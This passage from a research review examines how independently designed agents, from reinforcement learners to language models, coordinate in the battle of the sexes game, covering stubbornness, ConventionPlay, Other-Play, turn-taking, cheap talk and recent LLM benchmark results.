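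This is a mild problem because the payoffs of 3 and 2 are close together. If a player's favourite match is worth $a$ and the other match $b$, the stubborn share is $(a-b)/(a+b)$ and the failure rate is the square of that share. With payoffs of 2 and 1, a third of agents are stubborn and 11% of pairings fail. If the favourite match is worth nine times as much as the other, 80% are stubborn and 64% fail.

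The calculation leaves out the search for a match. This doesn't change the equilibrium if adaptive agents open with their favourite and toss a fair coin after each mismatch, because they then take as long to match with a stubborn partner as with each other. Every payoff in the table shrinks by the same proportion, about a fifth in a ten-round game, and the stubborn share stays at 20%. The type of adaptation matters much more. If the adaptive agents are pure copiers that open with their own favourite, two of them never match. The equilibrium then has 60% stubborn agents and 52% of pairings fail, exactly as in the mixed equilibrium of the one-shot game.

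A second important assumption is that all designers draw on one pool of strategies, whichever fan they are building. If some companies instead build only Bach fans and others only Stravinsky fans, the 20% mixture is unstable. When the Bach fans are slightly more stubborn than the Stravinsky fans, the Stravinsky fans do better by adapting more, which makes stubbornness more rewarding for the Bach fans. Eventually all the Bach fans insist and all the Stravinsky fans follow, so the convention is always to go to Bach. The designers have coordinated, but on an arbitrary outcome that favours one side. The result would be similar if one company could publish its choice first, since it would announce a stubborn agent and leave the others to adapt.

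Agents in the model also have no memory of a partner's past games and cannot refuse a partner. Where agents can walk away, as players on a Melting Pot map partly can, adaptive agents may avoid a stubborn one because they earn 2.5 a round with each other and only 2 with it.

### Insisting only on a fair split

An agent can resist a stubborn partner without becoming equally greedy. It could accept any arrangement that gives each player 2.5 on average, such as taking turns, and refuse to cooperate with a partner that demands more. Two such agents do as well as two adaptive ones. If such an agent never cooperates with a stubborn partner, both earn nothing.

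An agent loses less by refusing only some of the time. If it joins a stubborn partner in slightly fewer than five rounds out of six, the partner averages just under $3\times 5/6=2.5$ and would have done better by sharing. The agent still averages about 1.67, compared with 2 if it always gave way.

That small penalty works only if nearly everyone imposes it. A stubborn agent still earns 3 from each purely adaptive partner, so if half of its partners are purely adaptive, the others must join it in fewer than two-thirds of rounds to bring its average below 2.5. Complete refusal deters stubbornness until more than five-sixths of partners are purely adaptive. But each designer does better by building a purely adaptive agent and leaving others to refuse, because a purely adaptive agent earns 2.5 with fair-minded partners and earns more with stubborn partners than a fair-minded agent does.

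Theory gives some support for expecting moderate splits. Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2010), in *Symmetric players in repeated games*, study players who cannot assign themselves different roles in advance, so both must start with the same strategy. In an extreme version of the game, where a match gives one player 1 and the other nothing, they show that even very patient players cannot sustain an efficient split as uneven as 5/6 to 1/6, because both would hold out too long for the better role. Splits that are efficient from the outset give both players the same payoff. Because the result covers only symmetric players, it does not show that a fair-minded agent would do well against a mixed crowd of strangers.

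Fairness is also a clear standard only in the symmetric game. In the lopsided version, a Bach fan might insist on a fair coin while its partner insists on (2,2), and both could refuse on principle indefinitely. A designer may reasonably decide that being exploited for 2 points a round is better than risking that deadlock.

### ConventionPlay

Sriraman and colleagues trained agents to first find out whether a partner can change convention, then decide whether to follow it. Earlier methods train an agent mainly with partners that never change convention, so it learns to follow every partner, even those that would have followed it to a better convention.

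ConventionPlay starts with 30 or 40 fixed partners from separate self-play runs and groups them into conventions by how well they score together. It then trains adaptive partners, each a best response to at least two of the conventions but never all of them. The final agent trains with both the fixed and the adaptive partners. It cannot see which kind of partner it has, so it learns to try a more valuable convention for a few rounds, continue if the partner adopts it, and otherwise adapt to the partner.

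The main novelty is the limits on which conventions adaptive partners can follow. If every adaptive partner could follow every convention, the agent could simply learn to steer toward the best convention whenever a partner showed any flexibility. With limited partners, it has to find out which conventions its current partner can follow.

The table compares ConventionPlay with FCP when every convention has a different value. Each figure is a score, given as a percentage of the best possible score with that partner. "Learned" partners are trained and "scripted" ones are hand-written, and both kinds can adapt to some conventions.

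| Game | FCP, fixed partners | ConventionPlay, fixed | FCP, learned | ConventionPlay, learned | FCP, scripted | ConventionPlay, scripted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching one of eight actions | 95 | 86 | 39 | 81 | 49 | 51 |
| Six landmarks | 87 | 97 | 75 | 91 | 63 | 78 |
| Shared manufacturing task | 53 | 63 | 18 | 67 | 28 | 68 |

Sriraman and colleagues report a gain of 10 to 50% with adaptive partners and a loss of 0 to 5% with fixed ones. This fits most of the comparisons, but the loss can be larger. In the matching game, ConventionPlay loses nine percentage points with fixed partners on this measure, but less than one point of the raw score, which runs from 0 to 100. The two measures probably differ because the agent probes longest when its partner is stuck on a poor convention, and those partners contribute little to the raw score. In a version of the manufacturing task where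 only some conventions differ in value, ConventionPlay's raw score with fixed partners was 74, against 81 for the best alternative.

In the versions with equal payoffs, the agents have nothing to gain by steering and only need to agree. In the matching game, FCP agents scored 95 with fixed partners but 66 with learned adaptive ones, probably because both partners were followers and kept adjusting to each other. ConventionPlay's score fell much less, from 94 to about 86.

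In the manufacturing task, the agents failed differently. Both repeated harmless actions while waiting for the other to commit to a way of building the object. An older method called SyKLRBR fell from 88 to 9 on this task when its partners could adapt. SyKLRBR also trains with adaptive partners, but they learn from the whole range of conventions. Training with adaptive partners is evidently not enough. Limiting each partner to a selection of conventions probably helps, though the two methods differ in other ways.

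Sriraman and colleagues tested partners that adapted for a set number of rounds and then stopped. ConventionPlay did slightly worse than the best alternatives when partners stopped early, but increasingly better the later they stopped. Adding more adaptive partners to the training population helped up to a moderate number and then made little difference.

The separate gain of up to 40% from giving every convention equal weight came from a test in which four conventions gave the same reward but contained one, one, two and six compatible actions. The designer has to specify how many conventions to look for. The method worked best with the right number, but even with a wrong number it did better than no rebalancing. In the lopsided concert game, rebalancing would give a few Stravinsky runs as much weight as all the Bach runs, but it couldn't help if every run had settled on Bach.

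### Steering a partner that wants something else

All of ConventionPlay's games have a shared reward, so when the agent leads a partner from a convention worth 40 to one worth 80, both gain, and the partner has no reason to resist once it understands the change. In the symmetric concert game, a Bach fan that leads its partner from Stravinsky to Bach gains a point per round and the partner loses one, so the same probing behaviour becomes a way to extract a concession. In the lopsided game, moving from Stravinsky to Bach raises the total payoff from 4 to 5. A designer who cares about the sum could call that an improvement, but the Stravinsky fan still loses half of its payoff.

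Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, show steering of this kind. Their method, FURTHER, trains an agent to maximise its average reward after its partner has finished learning, whereas LOLA looks only a step or so ahead. In a repeated Bach or Stravinsky game, the agent led a simpler learner to the agent's favourite. If a partner needs $k$ mismatches before it gives way, a Bach fan earns $3(T-k)$ over $T$ rounds by insisting and $2T$ by giving way at once. Insisting therefore earns more whenever $T > 3k$, and an agent that maximises only long-run average reward will accept any finite wait.

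Steering can be harder when the agent does not know what its partner wants. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers learners that eventually do about as well as the best single action they could have chosen in hindsight. An agent that knows only this about its partner cannot always steer it to the outcome the agent would choose if it could commit first. The concert game is easier. Any such learner facing a partner who always picks Bach will end up picking Bach too, because it gets nothing from any other choice.

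Two agents that both try to steer face a version of the stubborn designers' problem. ConventionPlay's agents hold out for three to six rounds against a fixed partner in the 20-round matching game. Suppose a Stravinsky fan in a 20-round concert game gives up after six mismatches. A Bach fan earns 42 by outlasting it and 40 by giving way at once, so its designer should make it hold out. If the Stravinsky fan held out for seven rounds instead, the Bach fan would earn only 39 by outlasting it, less than it would get by giving way at once. The Stravinsky fan's designer therefore has a reason to add the extra round, and so does the Bach fan's designer. If both add it, the agents spend at least seven of the 20 rounds at different concerts.

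## Symmetry, turn-taking and messages as ways to avoid an arbitrary choice

Training with varied partners teaches an agent to cope with other agents' arbitrary choices. Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes the reward for making them. In every training episode, the method randomly renames the partner's options, using only renamings that leave the game unchanged. An agent then gains nothing by settling on one of several equivalent options, because the renaming could turn its partner's matching choice into any of them.

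Let $\Phi$ be the set of these renamings, which are called symmetries. The method searches for the pair of policies

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2)),$$

where $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the partner's policy after the renaming $\phi$, and every renaming is equally likely.

In the lever game, the nine levers worth 1 point are interchangeable, so an agent that always pulls the same one has a one in nine chance of matching a partner whose levers have been relabelled, and averages 0.11 points. The tenth lever is the only one that pays 0.9, so relabelling doesn't affect it. Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents learned to pull this lever and earned 0.9 with strangers as well as with their own partners.

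In Hanabi, renaming the five card colours doesn't change the rules. The table gives average scores out of 25. In the "card prediction" versions, the network was also trained to predict whether each of its own hidden cards could be played or discarded.

| Training method | With training partner | With strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
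| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, but it is specific to Hanabi. Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with an agent trained with both methods and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents from other seeds, so a good cross-play score does not guarantee good play with people.

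Renaming colours removes only the conventions that depend on particular colours. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention works under every renaming, so the training did not discourage it.

### Half the payoff of a convention

Renaming the concerts changes the payoffs, because the Bach fan would then earn 3 at Stravinsky. The payoffs stay the same only if the players also swap places. Hu and colleagues' definition of symmetry does not allow players to swap, but Treutlein and colleagues extended it to include such swaps.

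Under this symmetry, an agent can tell the concerts apart only as its own favourite and its partner's favourite. Suppose both agents pick their own favourite with probability $f$. They match when exactly one of them does so, which has probability $2f(1-f)$, and each is equally likely to be the one that gets its favourite. Each therefore averages

$$2.5\times 2f(1-f)=5f(1-f),$$

which is highest at $f=1/2$, where it equals 1.25. A pair with a convention averages 2.5.

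Without a shared signal or any history, Other-Play does no better with strangers here than ordinary self-play whose runs split evenly between the concerts. Both average 1.25, although every pairing of Other-Play agents matches half the time, while half the pairings of self-play agents always match and the other half never do. Other-Play agents also lose half their payoff with their own training partners.

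Even an average of 1.25 depends on the players sharing a reward, which both the original method and the extended version assume. If each fan instead maximises its own payoff, it can earn 1.5 against a partner who picks at random by always choosing its favourite. In that case, the only stable policy that treats the players alike is the mixed equilibrium, which averages 1.2.

Other-Play is more useful if the game has an option that stands out. Suppose there is a third concert that gives both players 1.5 and plays the same role as the 0.9 lever. Neither player likes it best, but two strangers can both choose it without an agreement, and 1.5 is better than 1.25.

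The lopsided game, with payoffs of (4,1) for Bach and (2,2) for Stravinsky, has no symmetry, so Other-Play reduces to ordinary self-play. Designers with different welfare functions may again train their agents to choose different concerts.

### Repeat or switch?

Symmetric agents can do better in repeated play because they can use a lucky match in one round to coordinate in the next. But Treutlein and colleagues show that Other-Play can produce incompatible agents in repeated games. In their example, two players each pull one of two levers in two rounds, gaining 1 point for a match and losing 1 for a mismatch. Both pull at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching levers.

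Either rule averages 0.5 points over the two rounds when both agents follow it, so Other-Play does not favor one over the other. When an agent that repeats meets one that switches, they average −0.5, because a chance match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second. Treutlein and colleagues found that some runs learned one rule and some learned the other. Goyal and Janssen had raised the same difficulty for human players 25 years earlier.

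Treutlein and colleagues' solution is a tie-breaker. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each record of play into a number. Each developer trains several policies, up to 32 in the experiments, and keeps the one whose records have the highest average. Agents from separate runs then coordinated almost as well as possible. However, the developers have to agree on the random network beforehand, which is as arbitrary as agreeing on a lever. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that this defeats the purpose of zero-shot coordination. They suggest that developers should share only high-level ideas, not seeds, parameters or code.

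A natural principle such as "repeat what worked" would still be allowed. It is a reasonable tie-breaker for levers, where nobody minds which one they pull. In the concert game, it gives one fan 3 points in every later round and the other fan 2, so a developer who cares about equality might prefer that the agents alternate. If the agents share their rewards, the two rules earn the same amount, so training does not favor either one.

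Differences between the players can create another arbitrary choice, over which of them should switch after a mismatch. Treutlein and colleagues tested a game in which one player has an extra task, so an agent can tell which role it has. Agents trained with Other-Play learned to have one particular player switch, though a rule that the other player switches would have worked as well. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to randomise, although this scores lower on Other-Play's objective. The lopsided concert game has the same problem, since it would work for either the Bach fan or the Stravinsky fan to give way after a mismatch.

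### A public coin

Following a fair coin that both players can see raises the average from 1.25 to the full 2.5. This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, an idea Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In such an equilibrium, each player gets a recommended action from a signal, and no player can gain by ignoring the recommendation as long as the others follow theirs. Following the coin qualifies because each match it can select is already an equilibrium.

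Showing agents the coin during training is not enough for strangers to coordinate, because one run may learn that heads means Bach and another that heads means Stravinsky. If runs split evenly between these codes, strangers match in half of all pairings and again average 1.25. Both players need to see the signal and interpret it the same way. A sign that reads "Bach tonight" would work for agents that already understand the words.

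In the lopsided game, the players also have to agree on the coin's odds. Whatever the odds, both players have reason to follow the coin once it has landed, but the Bach fan wants it to land on Bach as often as possible and the Stravinsky fan wants it to land on Stravinsky. A fair coin is one of many options, and different odds are best under different welfare functions.

People may also ignore a recommendation that they consider unfair. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, describes an experiment in which players received a public, non-binding suggestion. In a game with three equally good outcomes, suggesting one of them raised coordination from 40% to 98%. When the suggested outcome favoured one player, only 16% coordinated on it. A fair coin toss is less one-sided because each player has an equal chance of being favoured, but the result still gives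 one player more than the other.

### Taking turns

*The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments* (Hawkins and Goldstone, 2016) studied turn-taking with 568 people recruited online. In its game, Battle of the Exes, two former partners who want to avoid each other choose between two coffee shops, one better than the other. If they choose different shops, the one at the better shop gets the larger payoff and the other gets the smaller. If they choose the same shop, both get nothing. This is the symmetric concert game with one player's options renamed, since going to the better shop corresponds to insisting on one's favourite concert.

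Pairs played 50 or 60 rounds for prizes of 1 and 2 cents or 1 and 4 cents. In one version, both players chose at the same time and could not change their choices. In the other, they steered markers across a screen and could turn aside when they saw their partner heading for the same prize.

Pairs who could watch each other earned 84% of the available money, and pairs who chose simultaneously earned about 70%. Both groups did much better than they would have in the mixed equilibrium, where players avoid a collision in 44% of rounds with the closer prizes and 32% with the others. Hawkins and Goldstone measured fairness by dividing the number of larger prizes the less successful player won by the number the more successful player won, so perfect turn-taking scores 1. The average was 0.69 for pairs who could watch each other and between 0.51 and 0.62 for the rest, so many pairs fell well short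 of equal turns.

Larger stakes led to firmer conventions when players could watch each other. With prizes of 1 and 4 cents, players at first held out longer before turning aside, but they soon settled into a predictable pattern. With prizes of 1 and 2 cents, they more often settled each round separately. Instead of taking turns, some pairs used the position of the larger prize as a public signal. It moved randomly between the top and bottom of the screen, so if one player always went to the top and the other to the bottom, each won the larger prize about half the time.

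Turn-taking requires a memory of the previous round. Hawkins and Goldstone kept each pair together throughout and note that it is unclear how turn-taking would work if players changed partners every round. Two strangers who both alternate can also be out of step. If one starts with Bach and the other with Stravinsky, they never meet. If they start together but one switches every round and the other every two rounds, they meet half the time. Under the rule "after a match, both go to the other concert", a match gives both players the same starting point, but they still need another way to reach the first match, such as switching at random.

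When payoffs are unequal, two agents who are both willing to take turns can still disagree about how long each turn should be. In the lopsided game, alternating every round averages 3 for the Bach fan and 1.5 for the Stravinsky fan. Going to Bach twice for each visit to Stravinsky averages 3.33 and 1.33. The second schedule has a higher total payoff, but the first splits it more equally.

### Measuring turn-taking among learners

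Total payoffs don't always show whether agents take turns. A pair that goes to Bach for 50 rounds and then to Stravinsky for 50 ends with the same totals as a pair that alternates throughout. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) propose measures that take the order of the rounds into account, and test them in a game in which several agents compete for one jar of honey. An agent that reaches the jar alone gets the full reward, but if they all arrive together, none gets anything.

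Their main measure slides a window along the record of play, with one round in the window for each agent. For two agents, the score of a window is

$$\beta=\frac{4-\tau}{2}\left(\frac{f}{\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the total number of arrivals at the jar in those two rounds and $f$ is the number of different agents that arrived at least once. The score is 1 if each agent wins once, 0.25 if the same agent wins twice and 0 if both rounds end in collisions. The final score is the average over all windows. A pair that alternates scores 1, while a pair in which one agent wins 50 times and then the other wins 50 times scores only 0.26.

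Pairs of Q-learning agents that remembered who won the previous round scored 0.32, below the 0.49 for agents acting at random. With five agents, the learners scored 0.06 and random play 0.24. Yet the lowest earner of the five learners collected 96% as much reward as the highest. The scores rose early in training, then fell below the random level as the agents explored less. A deep-learning version did about as badly in a test with three agents.

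Short training and different payoffs weaken these results as evidence about the concert game. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained the pairs for only 1,000 episodes, while Q-learning agents in the earlier experiments on loss aversion needed more than 100,000 to take turns reliably. An agent that holds back in the honey game earns nothing, but a fan that gives way in the concert game still earns 2.

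### Why learners seldom take turns

Even agents that remember the last meeting have to learn what to do after each possible outcome. To alternate, they must go to Stravinsky after a match at Bach and to Bach after a match at Stravinsky. If the two responses were learned independently, and each was equally likely to be Bach or Stravinsky, only about one run in four would learn to alternate. Neural networks will probably learn it less often, since they tend to apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones. An agent that has learned to go to Bach after one kind of match is therefore likely to go there after the other.

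Once a pair has settled on Bach, neither agent can introduce turn-taking alone. If the Stravinsky fan starts going to Stravinsky every second round, its average falls from 2 to 1, because the Bach fan still goes to Bach. If the Bach fan does so instead, its average falls from 3 to 1.5. Even if both changed together, the Bach fan's average would fall from 3 to 2.5, so it has no reason to help.

Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure in their game. The reward for letting another agent win arrives only rounds later, when that agent returns the favour, and simple learners have difficulty connecting the reward to the earlier concession. The other agents also change as they learn, so an agent that returns a concession now may not do so later. The agents have no way to signal whose turn it is, and each learns to pursue the largest reward for itself. The delay matters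 less in the concert game, where giving way earns a reward of 2 immediately, but the other obstacles remain.

### Messages before play

If players can send messages before choosing, they can try to agree on a concert. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, tested this with people who played single rounds and could announce which option they planned to choose. The announcements were not binding. Crawford's survey, which combines this experiment with two later papers by the same researchers, gives these coordination rates:

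| Messages before play | Players coordinated |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Both players, one round | 55% |
| Both players, several rounds | 63% |
| One player only | 95% |

When only one player could send a message, the pair almost always met at the sender's favourite. Ellingsen and Östling explain this in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* with a model in which people think only a few steps ahead and tell the truth unless lying helps them. A listener who believes the message does best by going where the speaker plans to go, so a speaker who expects this announces their own favourite.

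Messages from both players help less because the announcements can conflict too. In Joseph Farrell's 1987 model, which Crawford describes, the players follow the first pair of announcements that name the same concert. If they never agree, they fall back on the mixed equilibrium. With payoffs of 3 and 2 and a single round of messages, each player should announce its favourite about 69% of the time. This raises the chance of meeting from 48% to 70% and the average payoff from 1.2 to 1.75. A second round raises the average to 1.96, but further rounds never take it above 2, which is what a player would get by giving way at once. When more rounds remain, each player has more reason to keep naming its favourite. Crawford reports that the experimental results were very close to predictions based on Farrell's work.

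One-way messages work well only if the players already agree on who speaks. Choosing the speaker with a fair coin would give each player 2.5 on average if the listener always followed, but then the players need a public coin again. In the lopsided game, a message from the Bach fan leads to (4,1) and one from the Stravinsky fan leads to (2,2), so the choice of speaker determines the outcome. In Ellingsen and Östling's model, a player that expects its partner to give way without communication would rather have no messages at all.

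The players also need a common language. The people in these experiments could name their options, but agents that invent a code while training together may give the same symbol different meanings in different runs. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) note in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* that learned message systems often fail with independently trained partners.

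### Following a partner's attention

Benintendi and colleagues' own method, MATE, uses a signal that refers directly to objects in the game. Each agent sees the game as an image, and its network gives some parts of the image more weight than others, a pattern called attention. At every step, each agent receives a map of its partner's attention from the previous step. An additional training objective rewards agents for attending to the objects that their partner will attend to next. MATE also uses Other-Play, so agents cannot rely on a fixed colour or position.

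In the simplest test, two agents score a point if they pick the same one of five cards. They have seven steps to direct their attention before each makes a private choice. Ordinary self-play agents always matched with their own partners but matched with strangers only 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Other-Play agents matched at chance with both. MATE agents matched 87% of the time with their own partners and 82% with strangers. Removing Other-Play, the partner's attention map or the additional objective reduced matching with strangers to chance.

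The advantage was less certain in a version of Overcooked where only one cook could see the recipe. MATE averaged 132 points with strangers, compared with 117 for Other-Play and 125 for a method that keeps the agents' choices unusually random during training. Results for the other two methods varied a lot between runs. The cooks' fields of view overlapped in only about two-thirds of the steps, which limited how often they could use each other's attention.

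MATE requires strangers to have some design in common. Both agents must produce attention maps in a compatible form and send them to each other, so an agent whose developer did not build this channel would have nothing to send. During training, the designer must also supply a detector for the objects that matter. Benintendi and colleagues have not tested MATE with people.

All their tasks also had a shared reward. In a concert game with a shared reward, a slight early lean towards Bach could draw both agents' attention there within a few steps. An early imbalance grows in a similar way during joint training, but here it would grow afresh in each encounter, so strangers would not need to have learned the same convention. If each fan instead maximised its own payoff, it would do better by keeping its attention on its preferred composer until its partner followed.

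## Conventions among language-model agents

Most language models have never practised the concert game with the partner they meet in a test. Any convention they follow must come from the human-written text they learned from, their fine-tuning as useful assistants, or the prompt that describes the game. For example, a model may have absorbed a general habit of compromise, or it may favour whichever option the prompt lists first.

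Being strangers therefore means something different for language models too. Two copies of one model share everything they learned but have never trained together, so "self-play" here means only that the same model plays both roles. Models from different developers are trained separately, but on much of the same text. They may follow the same convention without ever having played together, or they may interpret the same description of the game in opposite ways.

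The wording of a game can affect how language models play more than its payoffs do. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested four open models in a 50-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The three larger models cooperated in every round when the options were called Cooperate and Defect and the prompt asked for an immediate answer. When the options were called Circle and Square, the same three models cooperated 36 to 52% of the time.

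### Repeated games and turn-taking

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten-round games with other models and with simple scripted partners. In battle of the sexes, GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, even when its partner alternated between the two options, as people often do. When asked to predict its partner's choices, GPT-4 correctly predicted the alternation after a few rounds, but it did not use this prediction when making its own choice.

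Telling GPT-4 that the other player could make mistakes made it more forgiving in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In battle of the sexes, asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move before choosing its own led it to alternate, and people who played with this version coordinated with it more successfully. A partner-conditioned policy also connects prediction to choice, but here a change to the prompt was enough.

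GPT-4 is now an old model, and later evidence on turn-taking comes mostly from small or open models. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on games including a 50-round battle of the sexes, in which player A prefers the opera and player B prefers football. When the models answered immediately, pairs of copies that coordinated went to the opera in nearly every round, although B's prompt showed that B would earn more at the football.

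In 11 of the 12 pairings of different models, the players also met mostly or entirely at the opera, whichever model had which seat. So models from two developers shared a convention that neither had learned with the other. The convention might be "follow player A", but the opera was also listed first, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. If the models were following the order of the list, two developers could break the convention by listing the options in different orders in their prompts.

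When the models reasoned step by step before answering, player B chose football more often and the pairs coordinated less well. Thinking about the payoffs apparently led B to give more weight to its own payoff without giving the pair a new rule to follow.

The main measure in this study doesn't reward turn-taking. It compares how often each player chose each option with the nearest Nash equilibrium, and a distance of 0 is a perfect fit. With payoffs of 3 and 2, a pair that always went to the opera would have a distance of 0, while a pair that alternated perfectly would have a distance of 0.2. It was the round-by-round record that showed the players meeting at the opera. (The larger models did alternate rapidly in Matching Pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, and pairings with the smallest model lost that pattern.)

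In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested far more models, 25 in all, on 38 games, with neutral letters as option names and the order of the options randomised. The models' coordination rates were all between 62% and 85%, while their cooperation rates ran from 1.5% to 71.5%. The narrow range for coordination does not show that the models share a convention, because the rates pool six games, including two versions of battle of the sexes, two of Stag Hunt, and Matching Pennies. Even in a single game, two models could each match their own copies 75% of the time while favouring different options.

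Cooperation rates can change greatly between model versions. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Gemini Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over several generations. If conventions change in the same way, an agent used to coordinating with one version could miscoordinate with the next, as it might with a stranger.

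### Copies of one model in a single round

*GT-HARMBENCH*, by Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), puts the same kind of conflict into realistic stories about AI risk. Its 141 battle-of-the-sexes scenarios typically involve two organisations that both want a common standard or policy but prefer different ones. The model recommends a choice for each player in a separate query, reading the story from that player's point of view, and cannot communicate between the two queries.

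Across 15 models, the two recommendations matched in 47% of scenarios, compared with 80% when the players had no preference between the matches. The table gives results for six models. The last column shows the change in matching rate, in percentage points, when other models filled the second seat.

| Model | Copies, with a story | Copies, payoffs only | Change with other models |
|---|---|---|---|
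| Claude 4.5 Opus | 68% | 11% | −9.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 66% | 11% | −9.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 54% | 14% | +2.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 23% | +22.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37% | 94% | +11.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 23% | 36% | +21.3 |

The 47% average is close to the 48% for the mixed equilibrium of the concert game only by coincidence. When Cobben and colleagues repeated part of the benchmark five times, a scenario's most common outcome came up in 92% of the draws, averaged over all six types of game. The models mostly made stable choices, which matched in some scenarios and clashed in others.

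If a model chooses its own favourite with the same probability $f$ in either role, its copies match with probability $2f(1-f)$, which is never more than 50%. GPT-5 Nano's rate of 23% is what $f\approx0.87$ would produce. Claude 4.5 Opus reaches 68%, so it must often choose its own favourite in one role and its partner's favourite in the other. Something in the story probably makes one option look like the better meeting point from both roles.

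The third column supports this. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only a payoff table with options called A and B, the two Claude models fell to 11%, which corresponds to insisting about 94% of the time, so their convention had depended on the text. The very small Llama 3.2 3B rose to 94%, probably because it picked the same label from both seats, largely regardless of who preferred it. Its high score is therefore not evidence of good strategic reasoning.

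Agents that learn together would gradually move from such clashes to one of the two matches, but the language models get no reward in these tests and do not learn from them. Their mismatches mostly show that a model has no convention for the situation, whereas trained agents fail with strangers because they have learned conflicting conventions.

### Knowing that the partner is a copy

The models in *GT-HARMBENCH* were not told who the other player would be. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that their partner was running the same model. An agent told this can try to predict its partner's choice by working out what it would do itself. The study includes about 53,000 plays of many one-shot games, and battle of the sexes is one of seven types of two-player game it scores.

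Scores run from −1 for the worst outcome through 0 for the mixed equilibrium to 1 for the best. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in battle of the sexes. If the payoffs were 3 and 2, that would mean matching 72 to 79% of the time. Several of the 11 open models scored far below 0. The lowest was Gemma 4 e4B, a small Google model, at −0.88, which would mean matching about 6% of the time with the same payoffs.

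Shared identity helped in games where both players should do the same thing. It doesn't settle battle of the sexes, because "the same thing" can mean the same option or each player's own favourite. Copies that both reason "we should both pick the option called A" will coordinate, but copies that both reason "I should pick my favourite" will choose different options, even though their reasoning is just as similar. To coordinate, they need a rule based on something they both see in the same way, such as an option's name or a player's number. An agent that knows its partner is a copy still doesn't know which kind of rule the copy will use.

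The results for GPT-5.6 Luna suggest that newer models find such a rule more often. But these results are hard to compare with those for the open models because, as Sinishaw and colleagues note, the two groups ran on different systems and for different numbers of trials. Among the open models, size alone did not predict success.

### Why mixed pairings sometimes do better

Among trained agents, strangers usually do worse than partners. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, however, pairing different models raised the matching rate in battle of the sexes by 5.9 points on average, although it lowered results across all the games by 6.1 points. The models that insisted most on their preferred option gained the most. Two copies of GPT-5 Nano fail to match in about three-quarters of the scenarios, mostly because both insist, whereas a different model as the second player more often gives way. The two Claude models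 lost about 9 or 10 points because other models often interpreted the scenario differently.

This does not contradict the earlier result that strangers cannot outperform partners on average when every pair has reached an equilibrium. Two copies that both insist are not in equilibrium, since either would gain by switching. Cobben and colleagues evaluated the mixed pairings by combining answers the models had already given, which is valid because no answer depended on who the partner was. In a repeated game, each model could react to the other, and mixing could have a quite different effect.

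### Messages, mediators and conversation

Cobben and colleagues also tested versions of the stories with added sentences describing messages, contracts, payments or advice from a mediator. The mediator helped most, raising the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by 31 percentage points, to about 93%, over all six types of game. Like the public coin in the concert game, a mediator gives both players compatible recommendations.

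In the message condition, the models did not write to each other but read in their prompts that the other player had promised a particular action. Cobben and colleagues took the promised actions from a single good outcome, so the two players never announced conflicting plans. Such conflicts are the main problem when people exchange messages in battle of the sexes. Messages still did harm in Chicken, where two players drive towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Models often drove straight on when told that the other player would swerve, and crashes rose from 6% to 26%.

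In the Concordia contest, language-model agents talk and act in simulated social situations that are closer to ordinary life (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, 2025). In one scenario, a group of friends with different favourite pubs has to agree on where to meet. The contest's overall ranking also covers situations such as haggling, so a high rank is only weak evidence that an agent can settle a conflict over a meeting place.

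### A light bulb with two meanings

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test so far of language models playing as strangers. The players in every game share one reward, so they have no conflict over which convention to use. They fail to coordinate only because they don't know what their partner will do.

Their main example is a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob is on the other side of a wall. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can then guess the animal, which earns 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess and gain half a point.

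The light could mean "cat" or "dog", and either code earns 10 points if both players use it. Removing the wall always earns $10-5=5$. If Bob reads the signal correctly with probability $r$, signalling earns $20r-10$ on average, so it beats removing the wall only if $r$ is above 3/4. Strangers with no reason to expect one code over the other would read the signal correctly half the time and average 0, so they should remove the wall.

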